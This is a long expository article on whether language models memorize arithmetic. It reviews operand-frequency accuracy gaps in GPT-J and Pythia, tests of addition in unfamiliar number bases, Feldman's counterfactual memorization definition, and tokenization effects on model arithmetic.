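# Operand Frequency and Unfamiliar Number Bases as Tests of Memorized Arithmetic

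## What it would mean for a model to have memorized arithmetic

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. It processes text as tokens, small units that may be a word, part of a word, a digit or a whole number. Developers set the network's parameters, often billions of them, by training it to predict the next token across a very large body of writing, called the pretraining text. This text includes sums from sources such as textbooks, price lists and forum posts. Developers don't have to program in the rules of addition for the model to be able to continue "27 + 62 =" with 89. Researchers have argued since at least 2020 about whether models calculate such answers or recall them.

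Two tests check for memorized arithmetic by looking at which problems a model gets right. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, checked whether accuracy rises with operand frequency. An operand is a number in an operation, such as 23 or 18 in 23 × 18, and its frequency is how many times it occurs in the pretraining text, alone or near another term of the problem. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, asked models to do ordinary addition in an unfamiliar number base. Base 10 is the default condition, the one that training text usually assumes. A counterfactual base is a different base, such as 9, that the prompt tells the model to use.

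How the model is prompted also matters. In few-shot prompting, the prompt contains a few solved examples before the question, and the model's parameters don't change. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024), a model asked to work out (7 − 4) × 7 step by step wrote that 7 − 4 = 3, then that 3 × 7 = 21. If it had answered directly, it would have written only 21, and all the work would have happened inside the network.

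### Adding 27 and 62 in two bases

In positional notation, a digit's value depends on its position. In base *b*, the rightmost digit counts ones, the next counts *b*s, and the one after that counts *b*²s. The numeral 27 means 2 × 10 + 7 in base 10, but 2 × 9 + 7, or twenty-five, in base 9. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so the number after 8 is written 10.

Column addition works the same way in every base *b*. Starting from the right, you add the two digits in each column and any carry. If the total is below *b*, you write it down. If it is *b* or more, you subtract *b*, write what remains and carry 1 to the next column.

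In base 10, the right column of 27 + 62 gives 7 + 2 = 9, which is less than ten, so nothing carries. The left column gives 2 + 6 = 8, and the answer is 89. In base 9, the right column also adds up to nine, but nine equals the base, so the column becomes 0 and 1 carries. The left column is then 2 + 6 + 1, which is also nine, so it becomes 0 and 1 carries into a third column. The answer is 100. Converting to base 10 confirms this, because 27 and 62 in base 9 are 25 and 56, which sum to 81, and 100 in base 9 is 9 × 9 = 81.

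A model that answers 89 here has not produced a base-9 numeral, because base 9 has no digit 9. But some sums have the same answer in base 9 and base 10. For example, 12 + 34 is 46 in both, because neither column reaches nine.

This procedure requires access to the individual digits, which a language model often lacks. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that Llama3-8B represents every whole number from 0 to 1,000 as a single token. The model receives 226 as one symbol and has to learn from the text that it ends in 6.

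### Four accounts of a correct sum

When a model answers an arithmetic problem, the simplest explanation is that it has seen that particular problem before and retrieves the stored answer. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) reports a likely example. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, correctly added 12345678 and 87654321. When the last digit of the second number was removed, GPT-3 still answered 99999999 instead of 21111110. The researchers guessed that GPT-3 was remembering the first sum, which may appear many times on the internet, rather than calculating, but they did not check how often it appears.

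*Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) includes a control experiment in which a network can learn the training set only by memorizing it. Researchers kept the inputs of a binary addition task but replaced the answers with random strings. Because no rule connects the inputs to the answers, the network has to store every pair, and the stored pairs don't help it with inputs it has not seen.

A model might instead use a collection of partial rules. Nikankin and colleagues describe rules such as "the result lies between 150 and 180", each of which raises the score of every answer that fits. For 226 − 68, several of these rules favor 158. For 27 + 62, one rule might favor results from 80 to 95 and another might favor results ending in 9, and only 89 fits both. Such rules can solve a problem that never occurred in the training text, provided they cover it. In base 9, where 27 + 62 = 100, both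 rules would favor wrong answers.

A model might instead carry out a complete computation that is specific to base 10, equivalent to column addition with the carry fixed at ten. It would be able to add pairs of operands that never appeared together in training, but it could not work in base 9, which requires carrying at nine instead of ten. The most flexible possibility is a general procedure that works in whatever base the prompt specifies.

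| Process behind the correct base-10 sum | Expected with rare operands | Expected for 27 + 62 in base 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | Accuracy falls, because the text held fewer problems to store | Wrong, unless the text held this sum in base 9 |
| Partial rules | Accuracy falls where the rules for those numbers are weak or missing | Usually wrong, because the rules fit base-10 digits and ranges |
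| Base-10-specific computation | Little or no change | Wrong, unless the model converts to base 10 and back |
| Base-general procedure | Little or no change | 100 |

These predictions are for pure cases, and a real model may well mix them, storing the answer to 2 + 2 and computing 27 + 62. Even so, the two tests divide the accounts differently. Rare operands should lower the accuracy of a model that stores answers but not of one that computes them, whether or not it can change base. Base 9 should separate a model whose procedure works in any base from the other two, because a model that can add only in base 10 should fail there just as a lookup table would.

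### One word for several of these

Researchers use "memorized" loosely enough to cover almost any row of that table except the last. Razeghi and colleagues worry about a model "merely repeating answers seen during pretraining", which is the stored-answers account. Wu and colleagues contrast the "reciting" in their paper's title with a general, transferable procedure, so the term covers anything specialized to default conditions, including a flawless base-10 adder. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models add using "neither robust algorithms nor memorization", but in a section heading they call the neurons responsible "memorized heuristics". Both phrases are defensible, because the model has stored many narrow rules about the problems rather than the problems themselves.

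Other definitions start from behavior. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, score memorization on logic puzzles as accuracy multiplied by the share of solved puzzles that the model fails after a slight change. In arithmetic, this score would depend on what counts as a slight change. A model that can add any two numbers, but only in base 10, would score zero if the change were a new operand and high if it were a new base. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) defines "distributional memorization" as a correlation between a model's outputs and the distribution of its pretraining data, so a link between accuracy and operand frequency comes close to being memorization by definition.

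Even intervening on the network itself has not resolved the ambiguity. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed the parts of a 7-billion-parameter model's weights most involved in reciting training text. Scores on arithmetic-heavy tests fell to 66–74% of their original level, while logical reasoning held up. The researchers suggest that either the model had memorized the problems or precise calculation depends on narrowly used parts of the network, but they do not choose between these explanations.

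### Feldman's definition

The cleanest definition compares a model with a version of itself that never saw the example. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, wrote it down for systems that assign labels to inputs:

$$\text{mem}(A, S, i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] \; - \; \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i) = y_i]$$

*A* is the training method, *S* is the training set, and *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are the question and answer of example *i*. The first term is the probability that a model *h* trained on all of *S* answers example *i* correctly, and the second is the same probability when example *i* is left out of training. Feldman suggests treating an example as memorized when the difference exceeds a fixed value, such as 0.5.

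Suppose models answer 27 + 62 correctly 96% of the time when 27 + 62 = 89 is in their training data and 95% of the time when it isn't. The score is the difference, 0.01, and the models did not need the example to answer correctly. If accuracy without the example is instead 10%, the score is 0.86 and the models had memorized the answer. This definition counts only stored answers as memorized. It excludes a base-10 adder and a set of partial rules that covers the problem, because both work on sums that were absent from training.

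Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) extended the definition to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* and found that documents with many near-duplicates generally score low, because removing one copy leaves all the others. A model could therefore have 2 + 2 = 4 stored as a bare fact, and the sum could still score near zero. A fair test of common sums would have to delete every copy of the sum from the training data.

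The larger obstacle is the computation required. According to *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), estimating the score with a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² training runs per example, or about a hundred runs for a standard deviation of 0.1. Zhang and colleagues reduced the total by training 400 models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents, and reusing them for every example. Their models had about 112 million parameters. Pretraining a model with hundreds of billions of parameters 400 times to test whether it memorized 27 + 62 would be impractical. Researchers are still looking for substitutes that need less computation, for example in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026).

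Ruis and colleagues call exact retraining "intractable for any interesting number of documents and parameters", so they estimated its effect mathematically. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the outputs of two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 35 billion. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. They almost never contained the answer to a mathematical question, even when it appeared elsewhere in the 5 million. This is evidence against the models recalling stored answers, but it rests on an approximation and covers only simple problems that the models solved with written steps.

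### What a table of sums would require

We can also test for stored answers by counting the possible problems. The 90 two-digit numbers make 90 × 90 = 8,100 addition problems, counting 27 + 62 and 62 + 27 separately. The 9,000 four-digit numbers make 81 million.

A model with several billion parameters has room to store every four-digit sum, so capacity alone rules out the stored-answers account only for longer numbers. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which can only be memorized, and estimated capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The sum of two four-digit numbers takes one of 17,999 values, so storing it requires roughly 14 bits. Storing the sums for all 81 million pairs would therefore take about 1.1 billion bits, or some 320 million parameters if storage were perfectly efficient. By the same calculation,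 two-digit sums would need about 17,000 parameters and five-digit sums nearly 40 billion.

Exposure is the tighter limit on memorization, because a model cannot memorize a sum it never saw. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's researchers searched GPT-3's training data for 2,000 three-digit additions from their test set, written in two common formats, and found 17. GPT-3 got 80.2% of such additions right when the prompt included solved examples. The search would have missed sums laid out in columns or tables, but memorization could explain that accuracy only if those sums outnumbered the matches by nearly a hundred to one. The researchers also noticed that wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, a mistake one would expect from faulty calculation rather than faulty recall.

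*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) studies small models built only for arithmetic. Five-digit addition has 10 billion possible questions, counting numbers with leading zeros, and a training run covers at most 4 million of them. A model that reliably adds five-digit numbers after this training is doing something other than looking up memorized answers.

The counting argument is weakest for two-digit sums, which is a good reason to want behavioral tests. A large pretraining text could easily contain all 8,100 of these sums, and a table of them would take up a negligible part of a modern model. Both behavioral tests mostly use two-digit numbers. Razeghi and colleagues paired numbers below 100 with numbers from 1 to 50, and Wu and colleagues used two-digit addition.

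### Why the process matters to someone reading a score

A model that scores 98% on two-digit addition may have stored the answers, learned partial rules, or learned to compute in base 10, and the score alone can't distinguish these. The difference matters to a company that wants to use the model on invoices. If the model stored the answers, its score is almost no evidence of how it will handle four-digit amounts. If it learned partial rules, it will get most invoices right, but its errors will cluster in the cases those rules cover poorly. If it computes in base 10, it would be reliable on invoices but could still get timesheets wrong, because minutes carry at sixty.

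Wu and colleagues also conclude from their results that success on a standard benchmark is not sufficient evidence of full general ability at the task. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) makes a related argument using a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who observed that any finite record of correct sums fits both addition and other rules that give different answers for numbers nobody has tried yet. Similarly, a model trained on finitely many sums can learn to add within its training range without learning a rule that extends beyond it.

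This problem persists in better models. Nearly all the systems compared in *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) were excellent at addition. On multiplication and division, those that wrote little or no reasoning did very poorly, and those that did better used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. A near-perfect addition score therefore no longer distinguishes those systems, and the account that is true of a model's addition may not be true of its multiplication.

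## How accuracy follows operand frequency

To count how often the number 24 appears in a model's pretraining text, researchers need access to that text, and OpenAI has not released GPT-3's. Razeghi and colleagues therefore used three models from EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its training text along with its models. GPT-Neo-1.3B, GPT-Neo-2.7B and GPT-J-6B have 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and about 6 billion parameters. All three date from 2021 and are weak by current standards. EleutherAI trained them on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of English documents from 22 sources.

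The number 24 is more common in the Pile than 23, and multiplying by 24 is no harder in principle. Given two solved examples before a multiplication problem, GPT-J was over 20 percentage points more accurate when the first operand was 24 than when it was 23.

### Counting numbers in the Pile

The researchers counted every whole number of up to six digits, using a whitespace tokenizer, a program that splits text into words at the spaces. The counts ignore context, so a 24 in a date or a street address adds as much as a 24 in a times table. For a problem such as 23 × 18 = 414, they used three kinds of frequency:

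- The frequency of a single operand is the number of times 23 occurs anywhere in the Pile.
- The frequency of a pair of operands is the number of times 23 and 18 occur within five words of each other, in either order.
- The frequency of an operand plus the answer is the number of times 23 and 414 occur within five words of each other, in either order.

The last count comes closest to measuring whether the model could have seen the solved problem, although 23 and 414 can also appear near each other for unrelated reasons.

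The test problems combined a first operand below 100 with a second operand from 1 to 50, which makes 5,000 additions and 5,000 multiplications. The researchers chose all of the first operands from the 200 most frequent numbers in the Pile because they expected the models to have learned reliable representations of them. Even the "rare" operands occur millions of times, so the test compares common numbers with extremely common ones.

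Each question had the form "Q: What is 23 times 18? A:", and the model had to continue with 414. The prompt contained 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16 solved examples before the question. Because the choice of examples can affect the answer, the researchers drew them at random five times and averaged the results.

### The performance gap

To summarize how strongly accuracy depends on frequency, Razeghi and colleagues defined the performance gap:

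$$\Delta(\Omega) = \text{Acc}(\Omega_{>90\%}) - \text{Acc}(\Omega_{<10\%})$$

Ω lists each operand, or each pair when pair frequency is measured, with its frequency and the model's mean accuracy on the matching problems. The subscript >90% marks the most frequent tenth of the list, and <10% marks the least frequent tenth. Acc is the mean accuracy within a group.

Suppose we test twenty first operands, with these invented results:

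| First operand | Occurrences in the text | Accuracy across all second operands |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 million | 94% |
| 20 | 70 million | 86% |
| Sixteen others | 7 to 60 million | 30% to 85% |
| 83 | 6 million | 34% |
| 79 | 5 million | 26% |

With twenty operands, the top and bottom tenths by frequency contain two each. The two most frequent operands have a mean accuracy of 90% and the two least frequent have a mean of 30%, so the gap is 60 percentage points. The sixteen operands in the middle don't affect this gap. Razeghi and colleagues also plotted accuracy across the whole range of frequencies, which guards against drawing conclusions from only the most and least frequent operands.

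The real experiment had 100 possible first operands, so a single-operand gap compares about ten numbers with about ten others. The accuracy estimate for each number is fairly precise because the number appears in 50 problems with five sets of examples. But ten numbers are a small sample, and a few unusual ones could shift the result. The gaps for pairs use about 500 problems at each end.

Overall accuracy also limits how large the gap can be. If a model answers only 2% of problems correctly, the gap cannot exceed 20 points, even if all its correct answers involve the most frequent tenth. The same limit applies to a model that gets 98% right, because even if all its errors involve the least frequent tenth, its accuracy there is still 80%. Between 10% and 90% overall accuracy, the gap can reach 100 points.

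### Multiplication and addition

With two solved examples, GPT-J answered 35.9% of multiplication problems correctly and had a single-operand gap of 77.6 points. Since accuracy must be between 0% and 100%, its accuracy was at most 22.4% for the least frequent operands and at least 77.6% for the most frequent, both far from the 35.9% average.

GPT-J was much better at addition, with 88.2% accuracy and a gap of 16.8 points. The full results are:

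| Operation and number of solved examples | Accuracy (%) | Gap by single operand | Gap by pair of operands | Gap by operand plus answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, 0 | 5.4 | 18.0 | 20.6 | 30.8 |
| Multiplication, 2 | 35.9 | 77.6 | 79.3 | 89.9 |
| Multiplication, 4 | 39.2 | 70.8 | 76.4 | 83.5 |
| Multiplication, 8 | 42.9 | 74.6 | 80.8 | 86.0 |
| Multiplication, 16 | 40.9 | 73.3 | 77.7 | 82.6 |
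| Addition, 0 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| Addition, 2 | 88.2 | 16.8 | 21.7 | 21.9 |
| Addition, 4 | 91.4 | 15.0 | 24.8 | 26.4 |
| Addition, 8 | 89.6 | 16.3 | 26.5 | 29.6 |
| Addition, 16 | 88.6 | 16.4 | 27.3 | 31.0 |

Whenever the prompt included examples, the gap was largest when the researchers counted how often an operand appeared near the answer. For two-shot multiplication (with two solved examples), the gap was 89.9 points, so GPT-J got at most about one problem in ten right when the first operand and the answer rarely occur near each other. We would expect this if the model had stored some products. But the gap is nearly as large when only the operand is counted, and the frequency of 23 alone doesn't show whether the text contained 23 × 18 = 414.

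The first two examples made the biggest difference, raising addition accuracy from 1.6% to 88.2%. This suggests that without them GPT-J mostly did not treat the prompt as a request for a sum. The low accuracy also kept the gaps small when the prompt had no examples. With addition accuracy at 1.6%, the gap could not have exceeded 16 points, and it was 8.4.

Further examples had less effect. For multiplication, accuracy and the gaps each stayed within a range of about ten points. For addition, the single-operand gap barely moved, but the gap by operand plus answer rose from 21.9 to 31.0 points. Razeghi and colleagues report that the gap generally grows as examples are added, and suggest that the examples may direct the model toward patterns in its pretraining text. In plain arithmetic, that growth is clear only for addition, on the two counts that involve a second number.

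### Hiding the operation

The researchers also replaced "plus" or "times" with the symbol "#", a variation they took from the evaluation of an earlier large model, Megatron-Turing. The model has to work out from the examples which operation "#" stands for and then apply it. If the examples show that 5 # 4 is 20 and 3 # 6 is 18, then "#" means "times" and 23 # 18 is 414. There is no zero-example version because the question would have no definite answer without examples.

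GPT-J was much less accurate when the prompt hid the operation. With two examples, it got 7.8% of the hidden additions right, compared with 88.2% when the prompt used the word "plus". With sixteen examples, accuracy rose to 26.2%, and the gap by operand-plus-answer frequency grew from 28.3 to 49.9 points. Accuracy on hidden multiplication rose from 3.1% to 11.0%, and its gap grew from 14.2 to 42.6 points.

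GPT-J could add most of these numbers when told to, so the low scores come from failing to identify the operation. Razeghi and colleagues suggest that GPT-J may instead have been matching patterns from the pretraining text. The widening gaps fit this suggestion, since the extra correct answers were disproportionately on problems whose numbers often occur together. However, part of the widening was possible only because accuracy rose. At 3.1% accuracy, the gap for hidden multiplication could not have exceeded 31 points.

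### Converting units of time

In seven further tasks, the model had to convert between neighboring units, as in "What is 24 hours in minutes?" The question omits the multiplier, 60, so the model has to supply it. Razeghi and colleagues expected this to be easier than two-digit multiplication, because the multiplier is the same for every question in a task. They counted how often the number occurs near the name of the starting unit, for example 24 near "hour". In separate counts, they also required the multiplier or the answer to appear nearby.

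| Conversion | Accuracy with 2 examples (%) | Gap with 2 examples | Accuracy with 16 examples (%) | Gap with 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to seconds | 25.5 | 62.5 | 58.4 | 82.7 |
| Hours to minutes | 19.4 | 58.0 | 42.8 | 80.1 |
| Days to hours | 12.1 | 28.9 | 43.3 | 62.8 |
| Weeks to days | 13.1 | 43.5 | 28.0 | 22.1 |
| Months to weeks | 30.1 | 8.5 | 84.5 | 43.4 |
| Years to months | 21.8 | 58.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 |
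| Decades to years | 76.5 | 38.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

In most of these tasks, additional examples improved accuracy but widened the gap between common and rare conversions. For example, GPT-J reached 84.5% accuracy in converting months to weeks but still had a gap of 43.4 points.

These figures are less reliable than the arithmetic ones. The minutes-to-seconds task had 79 questions and the others had 100 each, so each gap compares about ten questions with about ten others. With no examples, GPT-J's accuracy on minutes to seconds was 1.3%, and its gap was 12.5 points when the count included the answer. A single correct conversion would produce both numbers, if it was one of the 79 questions overall and one of the eight questions in the top tenth. Small samples may also explain why the gap for weeks to days fell from 70.6 points with eight examples to 22.1 with sixteen, an odd result given that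 accuracy stayed at about 28%.

Converting decades to years is the exception. Accuracy rose from 76.5% with two examples to 96.7% with four, 99.6% with eight and 100% with sixteen, and the gap fell from 38.8 points to 2.9 and then to zero. Razeghi and colleagues attribute this to the task's simplicity, since the model only has to append a 0 to the number. They add that they may have missed a frequency effect by counting the wrong thing.

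The zero gap at 100% accuracy is uninformative by itself, because a model that makes no errors cannot have a gap. The result with four examples is more informative because the gap was 2.9 points, when at 96.7% accuracy it could have been as large as 33. GPT-J's remaining errors were therefore not concentrated on rare numbers, and it seems to have learned a rule for this task that works for both common and uncommon numbers.

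### Smaller models

Razeghi and colleagues repeated the arithmetic tests on GPT-Neo-1.3B and GPT-Neo-2.7B with two and eight examples. Both models were less accurate than GPT-J, and the problems they solved mostly had frequent operands. The researchers take this as a sign that smaller models also rely on the pretraining text, "although to a much lower extent than the larger ones".

That comparison is hard to interpret because a model that solves very few problems cannot have a large gap. If a small model is right only about the ten most common numbers and a larger one is right about those and thirty more, both depend heavily on frequency. Their gaps could differ simply because the larger model solves more problems.

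### What changed in the published version

The figures above come from the February 2022 preprint. The conference version, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022), came out in December with a slightly different title and new arithmetic results. Both operands ran from 0 to 99, which doubled the number of problems to 10,000 per operation. The single-operand gap covered problems with the number in either position, not just the first. The conference version also replaced the whitespace tokenizer with a modified version of one from spaCy, a language-processing library.

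With two examples, GPT-J's multiplication accuracy fell to 25.5%, as one would expect with larger second operands, and its single-operand gap was 69.2 points. Addition accuracy fell to 80.6%, and the gap rose from 16.8 to 29.2 points. The main finding therefore held after the changes and became stronger for addition.

The effect of additional examples held up less well in the published version. In the preprint, the addition gap by operand plus answer rose from 21.9 points with two examples to 31.0 with sixteen. In the published version it fell from 44.5 to 22.4, and the single-operand gap fell from 29.2 to 17.9. The published text still describes an increasing trend "other than some exceptional cases", but its addition results show a decrease. For hidden addition, the gap by operand plus answer rose from 17.1 points with two examples to 49.4 with four, then fell to 23.8 with sixteen.

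Some of the gaps in the time conversions depend considerably on the counting method. GPT-J's accuracies are identical in the preprint and the published version, which suggests that the researchers recounted the text and kept the model's answers. But for months to weeks with eight examples, the gap by number, unit and answer fell from 24.0 points to 5.0. Most of the large gaps stayed large, so the overall pattern doesn't depend on the tokenizer, but the exact size of a gap measured on a hundred questions is only a rough guide.

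In the published version, Razeghi and colleagues also tested whether stored answers explain the effect. They first confirmed that GPT-J did better on problems whose operands and answer all occur together more often. They then removed groups of three numbers with an average accuracy above 85%, which they treated as probably memorized. Among the remaining problems, accuracy still depended strongly on the frequency of single operands and of pairs. They conclude that the effect of frequency goes "beyond pure memorization of the numerical terms", although their results are often cited as evidence of memorization. However, their filter is indirect, because they infer that a problem was memorized from the model's success on it.

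They also consider whether GPT-J might know how to multiply but fail to recognize rare numbers well enough to apply the procedure. They doubt it, because even the least frequent operands occurred millions of times. They argue that the distinction would make little difference, since a model that cannot identify numbers lacks a prerequisite for numerical reasoning. This is a reasonable position for a user who needs the right product, but the distinction is important to someone who wants to know whether the model has a multiplication procedure.

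### What the researchers claim

Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned arithmetic would be about as accurate at multiplying a number by 23 as by 24. GPT-J was not, so they question how much such models generalize beyond their pretraining data. They recommend that anyone who claims a model can reason first show that its accuracy is robust to how often the test's terms appear in that data.

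Razeghi and colleagues consider OpenAI's search for test sums in GPT-3's training data insufficient to rule out memorization, because the frequency of a single number was enough to predict GPT-J's accuracy. To make similar checks easier, Razeghi, Mekala and colleagues released *Snoopy*, an online tool with term counts for the Pile and the results of EleutherAI's models on more than 20 benchmarks.

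They do not claim that operand frequency causes the accuracy gap, and they say that other factors could explain the correlation, a possibility the next section examines. They also say that a gap of zero may be necessary for a claim of reasoning but is probably not sufficient. For example, a flawless base-10 adder would have no gap but would still fail in base 9.

### Pythia and other open models

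The most direct replication comes from *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), which used 16 EleutherAI models, also called Pythia, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All were trained on the Pile or on a version of it with near-duplicate documents removed. The researchers knew the order of the training text and saved 154 checkpoints, or copies, of each model during training. They could therefore count how often an operand had occurred in the text before each checkpoint, and track how the accuracy gap between frequent and rare operands changed.

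They used the same question format and operand ranges as the preprint, and tested the models trained on the deduplicated text. At the end of training, the single-operand gaps for multiplication were:

| Parameters | Gap with 0 examples | Gap with 4 examples | Gap with 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 12.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 |
| 1 billion | 15.2 | 12.8 | 12.2 |
| 2.8 billion | 4.0 | 66.0 | 66.6 |
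| 12 billion | 42.2 | 75.6 | 62.4 |

With four examples, the largest Pythia model's gap is 75.6 points, close to GPT-J's 70.8. Repeated documents in the Pile are therefore unlikely to have caused the original result, because most of them had been removed from Pythia's training data.

Biderman and colleagues call the link between frequency and accuracy an emergent property of larger models. But they report that models below 1 billion parameters rarely solved the problems, even with 16 examples, so those models had little room for an accuracy gap. The 2.8-billion-parameter model's gap rose from 4.0 points with no examples to 66.0 with four, much like the rise in GPT-J's gap when examples were first added.

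The gap between common and less common operands also grew during training, at least over the 300 billion tokens these models saw. With four examples, the 12-billion-parameter model had a gap of 13.2 points after 13,000 training steps, 47.0 after 65,000 and 75.6 at the end, after 143,000. Biderman and colleagues describe a "phase change" after step 65,000, with no correlation at earlier checkpoints. Their multiplication figures look more gradual, since the gap had already reached 29.0 points by step 39,000.

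Pythia did not establish whether frequency causes the difference. Biderman and colleagues could have tested this by changing the training data to make 23 as common as 24, but they did not. They did run a similar experiment on gender bias, in which they went back to a late checkpoint and repeated the rest of training with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. The models' measured bias fell, and they could attribute the reduction to the altered text.

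A search found no results for the same arithmetic test on OLMo, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI releases with its training data. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) used OLMo and GPT-J for a related study of facts, such as a country's currency or a company's chief executive. It measured how well a simple linear function could approximate the model's computation of the answer from the subject. This measure had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subject and answer occur together, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for that of the answer alone. This ordering resembles the results for GPT-J's arithmetic, where counting how often the operand and answer occur together gave the largest gaps.

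Number frequency may matter in the solved examples as well as in the question. In a master's thesis at Virginia Tech, *Study of Pretraining Bias and Frequencies*, Taware (2023) varied the numbers in the examples and found that frequent ones improved performance.

Larger numbers tend to be both rarer and harder to work with, which makes the effects of frequency and size difficult to separate. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) addressed this by asking models to count the items in a list and comparing accuracy with the size of the correct number and with its frequency in a large collection of web text. In every case, accuracy correlated more strongly with frequency than with size. However, a number's size affects the difficulty of multiplication in ways it doesn't affect counting.

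## Whether a frequency gap shows memorization

To get from GPT-J's performance gap to the conclusion that it did not compute its answers, we need an argument like this one:

1. A solver that computes is indifferent to operand frequency, meaning that it does as well on rare operands as on common ones.
2. GPT-J is not indifferent to operand frequency.
3. Therefore, GPT-J does not compute.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. Razeghi and colleagues rely on something like the first premise but do not draw the conclusion. Anyone who cites the result as evidence of memorization must also assume that a model which does not compute is recalling stored answers, but a model that relies on partial rules fits neither description well.

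### Solvers that compute and still make mistakes

The argument that a frequency gap shows memorization assumes that a solver that computes would be equally accurate on common and rare operands. This is true of a pocket calculator, because it never makes a mistake. But if the assumption covers only flawless solvers, the gap shows only that GPT-J is not flawless, which was already clear from its 40.9% accuracy on multiplication with sixteen solved examples. To show more, the assumption must also hold for solvers that compute and sometimes make mistakes, and there is little reason to expect their mistakes to be spread evenly across problems. Most people doing mental arithmetic find 20 × 30 easier than 83 × 47, whether or not they have seen either problem before.

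Small networks that learn only arithmetic also make uneven mistakes. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained networks to add two, three or four numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 999, so no operand was more frequent than another. It then tested the networks that got over 97% of ordinary problems right on awkward ones, such as 999 + 999, where every column carries. The networks remained generally accurate, but they were less accurate with more operands, especially on problems with difficult carries or sums near a digit boundary. Operand frequency can't explain this unevenness, but the frequency of carry patterns might, because long chains of carries are rare in random sums.

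A solver that mostly computes can still have a frequency gap. *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023) trained a small network from scratch on 300,000 multiplication problems with factors of one to ten digits, choosing each length equally often. Each added digit gives about ten times as many possible numbers, so any particular number appeared about a tenth as often as one that was a digit shorter. The network got 95% of test problems right when both factors had two digits, 62% when both had three and 9% when both had four.

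Recall explains almost none of the 62%. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and the training set held about 3,000 of them, or less than 0.4%. The network was therefore solving mostly unseen problems, yet it did far better on the shorter, more frequent numbers. The experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of frequency.

A frequency gap could also come from the way a language model learns a procedure. The model has to learn from text that 24 is two tens and four ones, and it gets more practice with common numbers than with rare ones. That practice could improve the computation itself. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Pythia models above 410 million parameters generally did better on four tasks when related phrases from the question and answer occurred together more often in the Pile. The paper notes that either memorization or better generalization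 from more relevant text could explain this trend. In translation, for example, performance rose with the counts, but the paper found no significant correlation between the models' probabilities and those of the pretraining text, which is how it measures memorization.

### What frequent numbers have in common

GPT-J's accuracy clearly rises with operand frequency, but frequent numbers also tend to be easier to multiply, so the correlation can't establish whether frequency itself affects accuracy. It does if changing only how often 23 occurs in the training data would change GPT-J's accuracy on 23.

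Problems with frequent operands are easier partly because those operands tend to be small. People write small numbers more often than large ones, and small operands have small products. Multiplying 15 by the whole numbers from 1 to 50 gives at most 750, whereas multiplying 95 by the same numbers gives a four-digit answer in 40 of the 50 cases. Longer answers give a model more chances to make a mistake. A model that gets each part of an answer right 80% of the time, independently of the other parts, will get a two-part answer right only 64% of the time.

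Round numbers are also common, because people use them for prices, ages and estimates. They are easy to multiply, since 30 × 47 is 3 × 47 with a zero on the end. Some very small operands, such as 0 and 1, need hardly any arithmetic.

A subtler difference is in how the model reads and writes numbers. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) lists GPT-J among the models that split numbers by pure byte pair encoding. This method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighboring pair until the vocabulary reaches a set size, so common strings are more likely than rare ones to become single tokens. In GPT-3's vocabulary, nearly all three-digit multiples of 10 have their own token, but many other three-digit numbers don't. This probably matters less for GPT-J's operands, which are below 100, than for their products, which go up to 4,950.

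Singh and Strouse measured how much tokenization can affect addition by having GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 add numbers of seven to nine digits. Both models group digits in threes, starting from the left. In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, the first operand becomes 830, 208 and 0, while the answer becomes 118, 315 and 36, so the groups don't line up. Inserting commas, as in 8,302,080 + 3,529,456 = 11,831,536, lines them up by making the grouping start from the right. With eight solved examples, the commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

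People usually write large numbers with commas, so the improvement from adding them could itself have been an effect of frequency. Singh and Strouse tested this with less familiar separators, such as the # in 8#302#080, and GPT-3.5 did about as well as with commas.

Singh and Strouse also found that GPT-3.5's errors were very regular. Without separators, the model got only 8.25% of problems right when the answer had more digits than either operand. In nearly all the rest, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. The number of carries had no clear effect, although more carries make addition harder for people. Singh and Strouse take this pattern as a sign that the model uses some algorithm rather than loosely matching similar problems in the training text. The model is very unlikely to have stored sums of random eight-digit numbers, yet its accuracy changed by 22 points when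 only the grouping of the digits changed.

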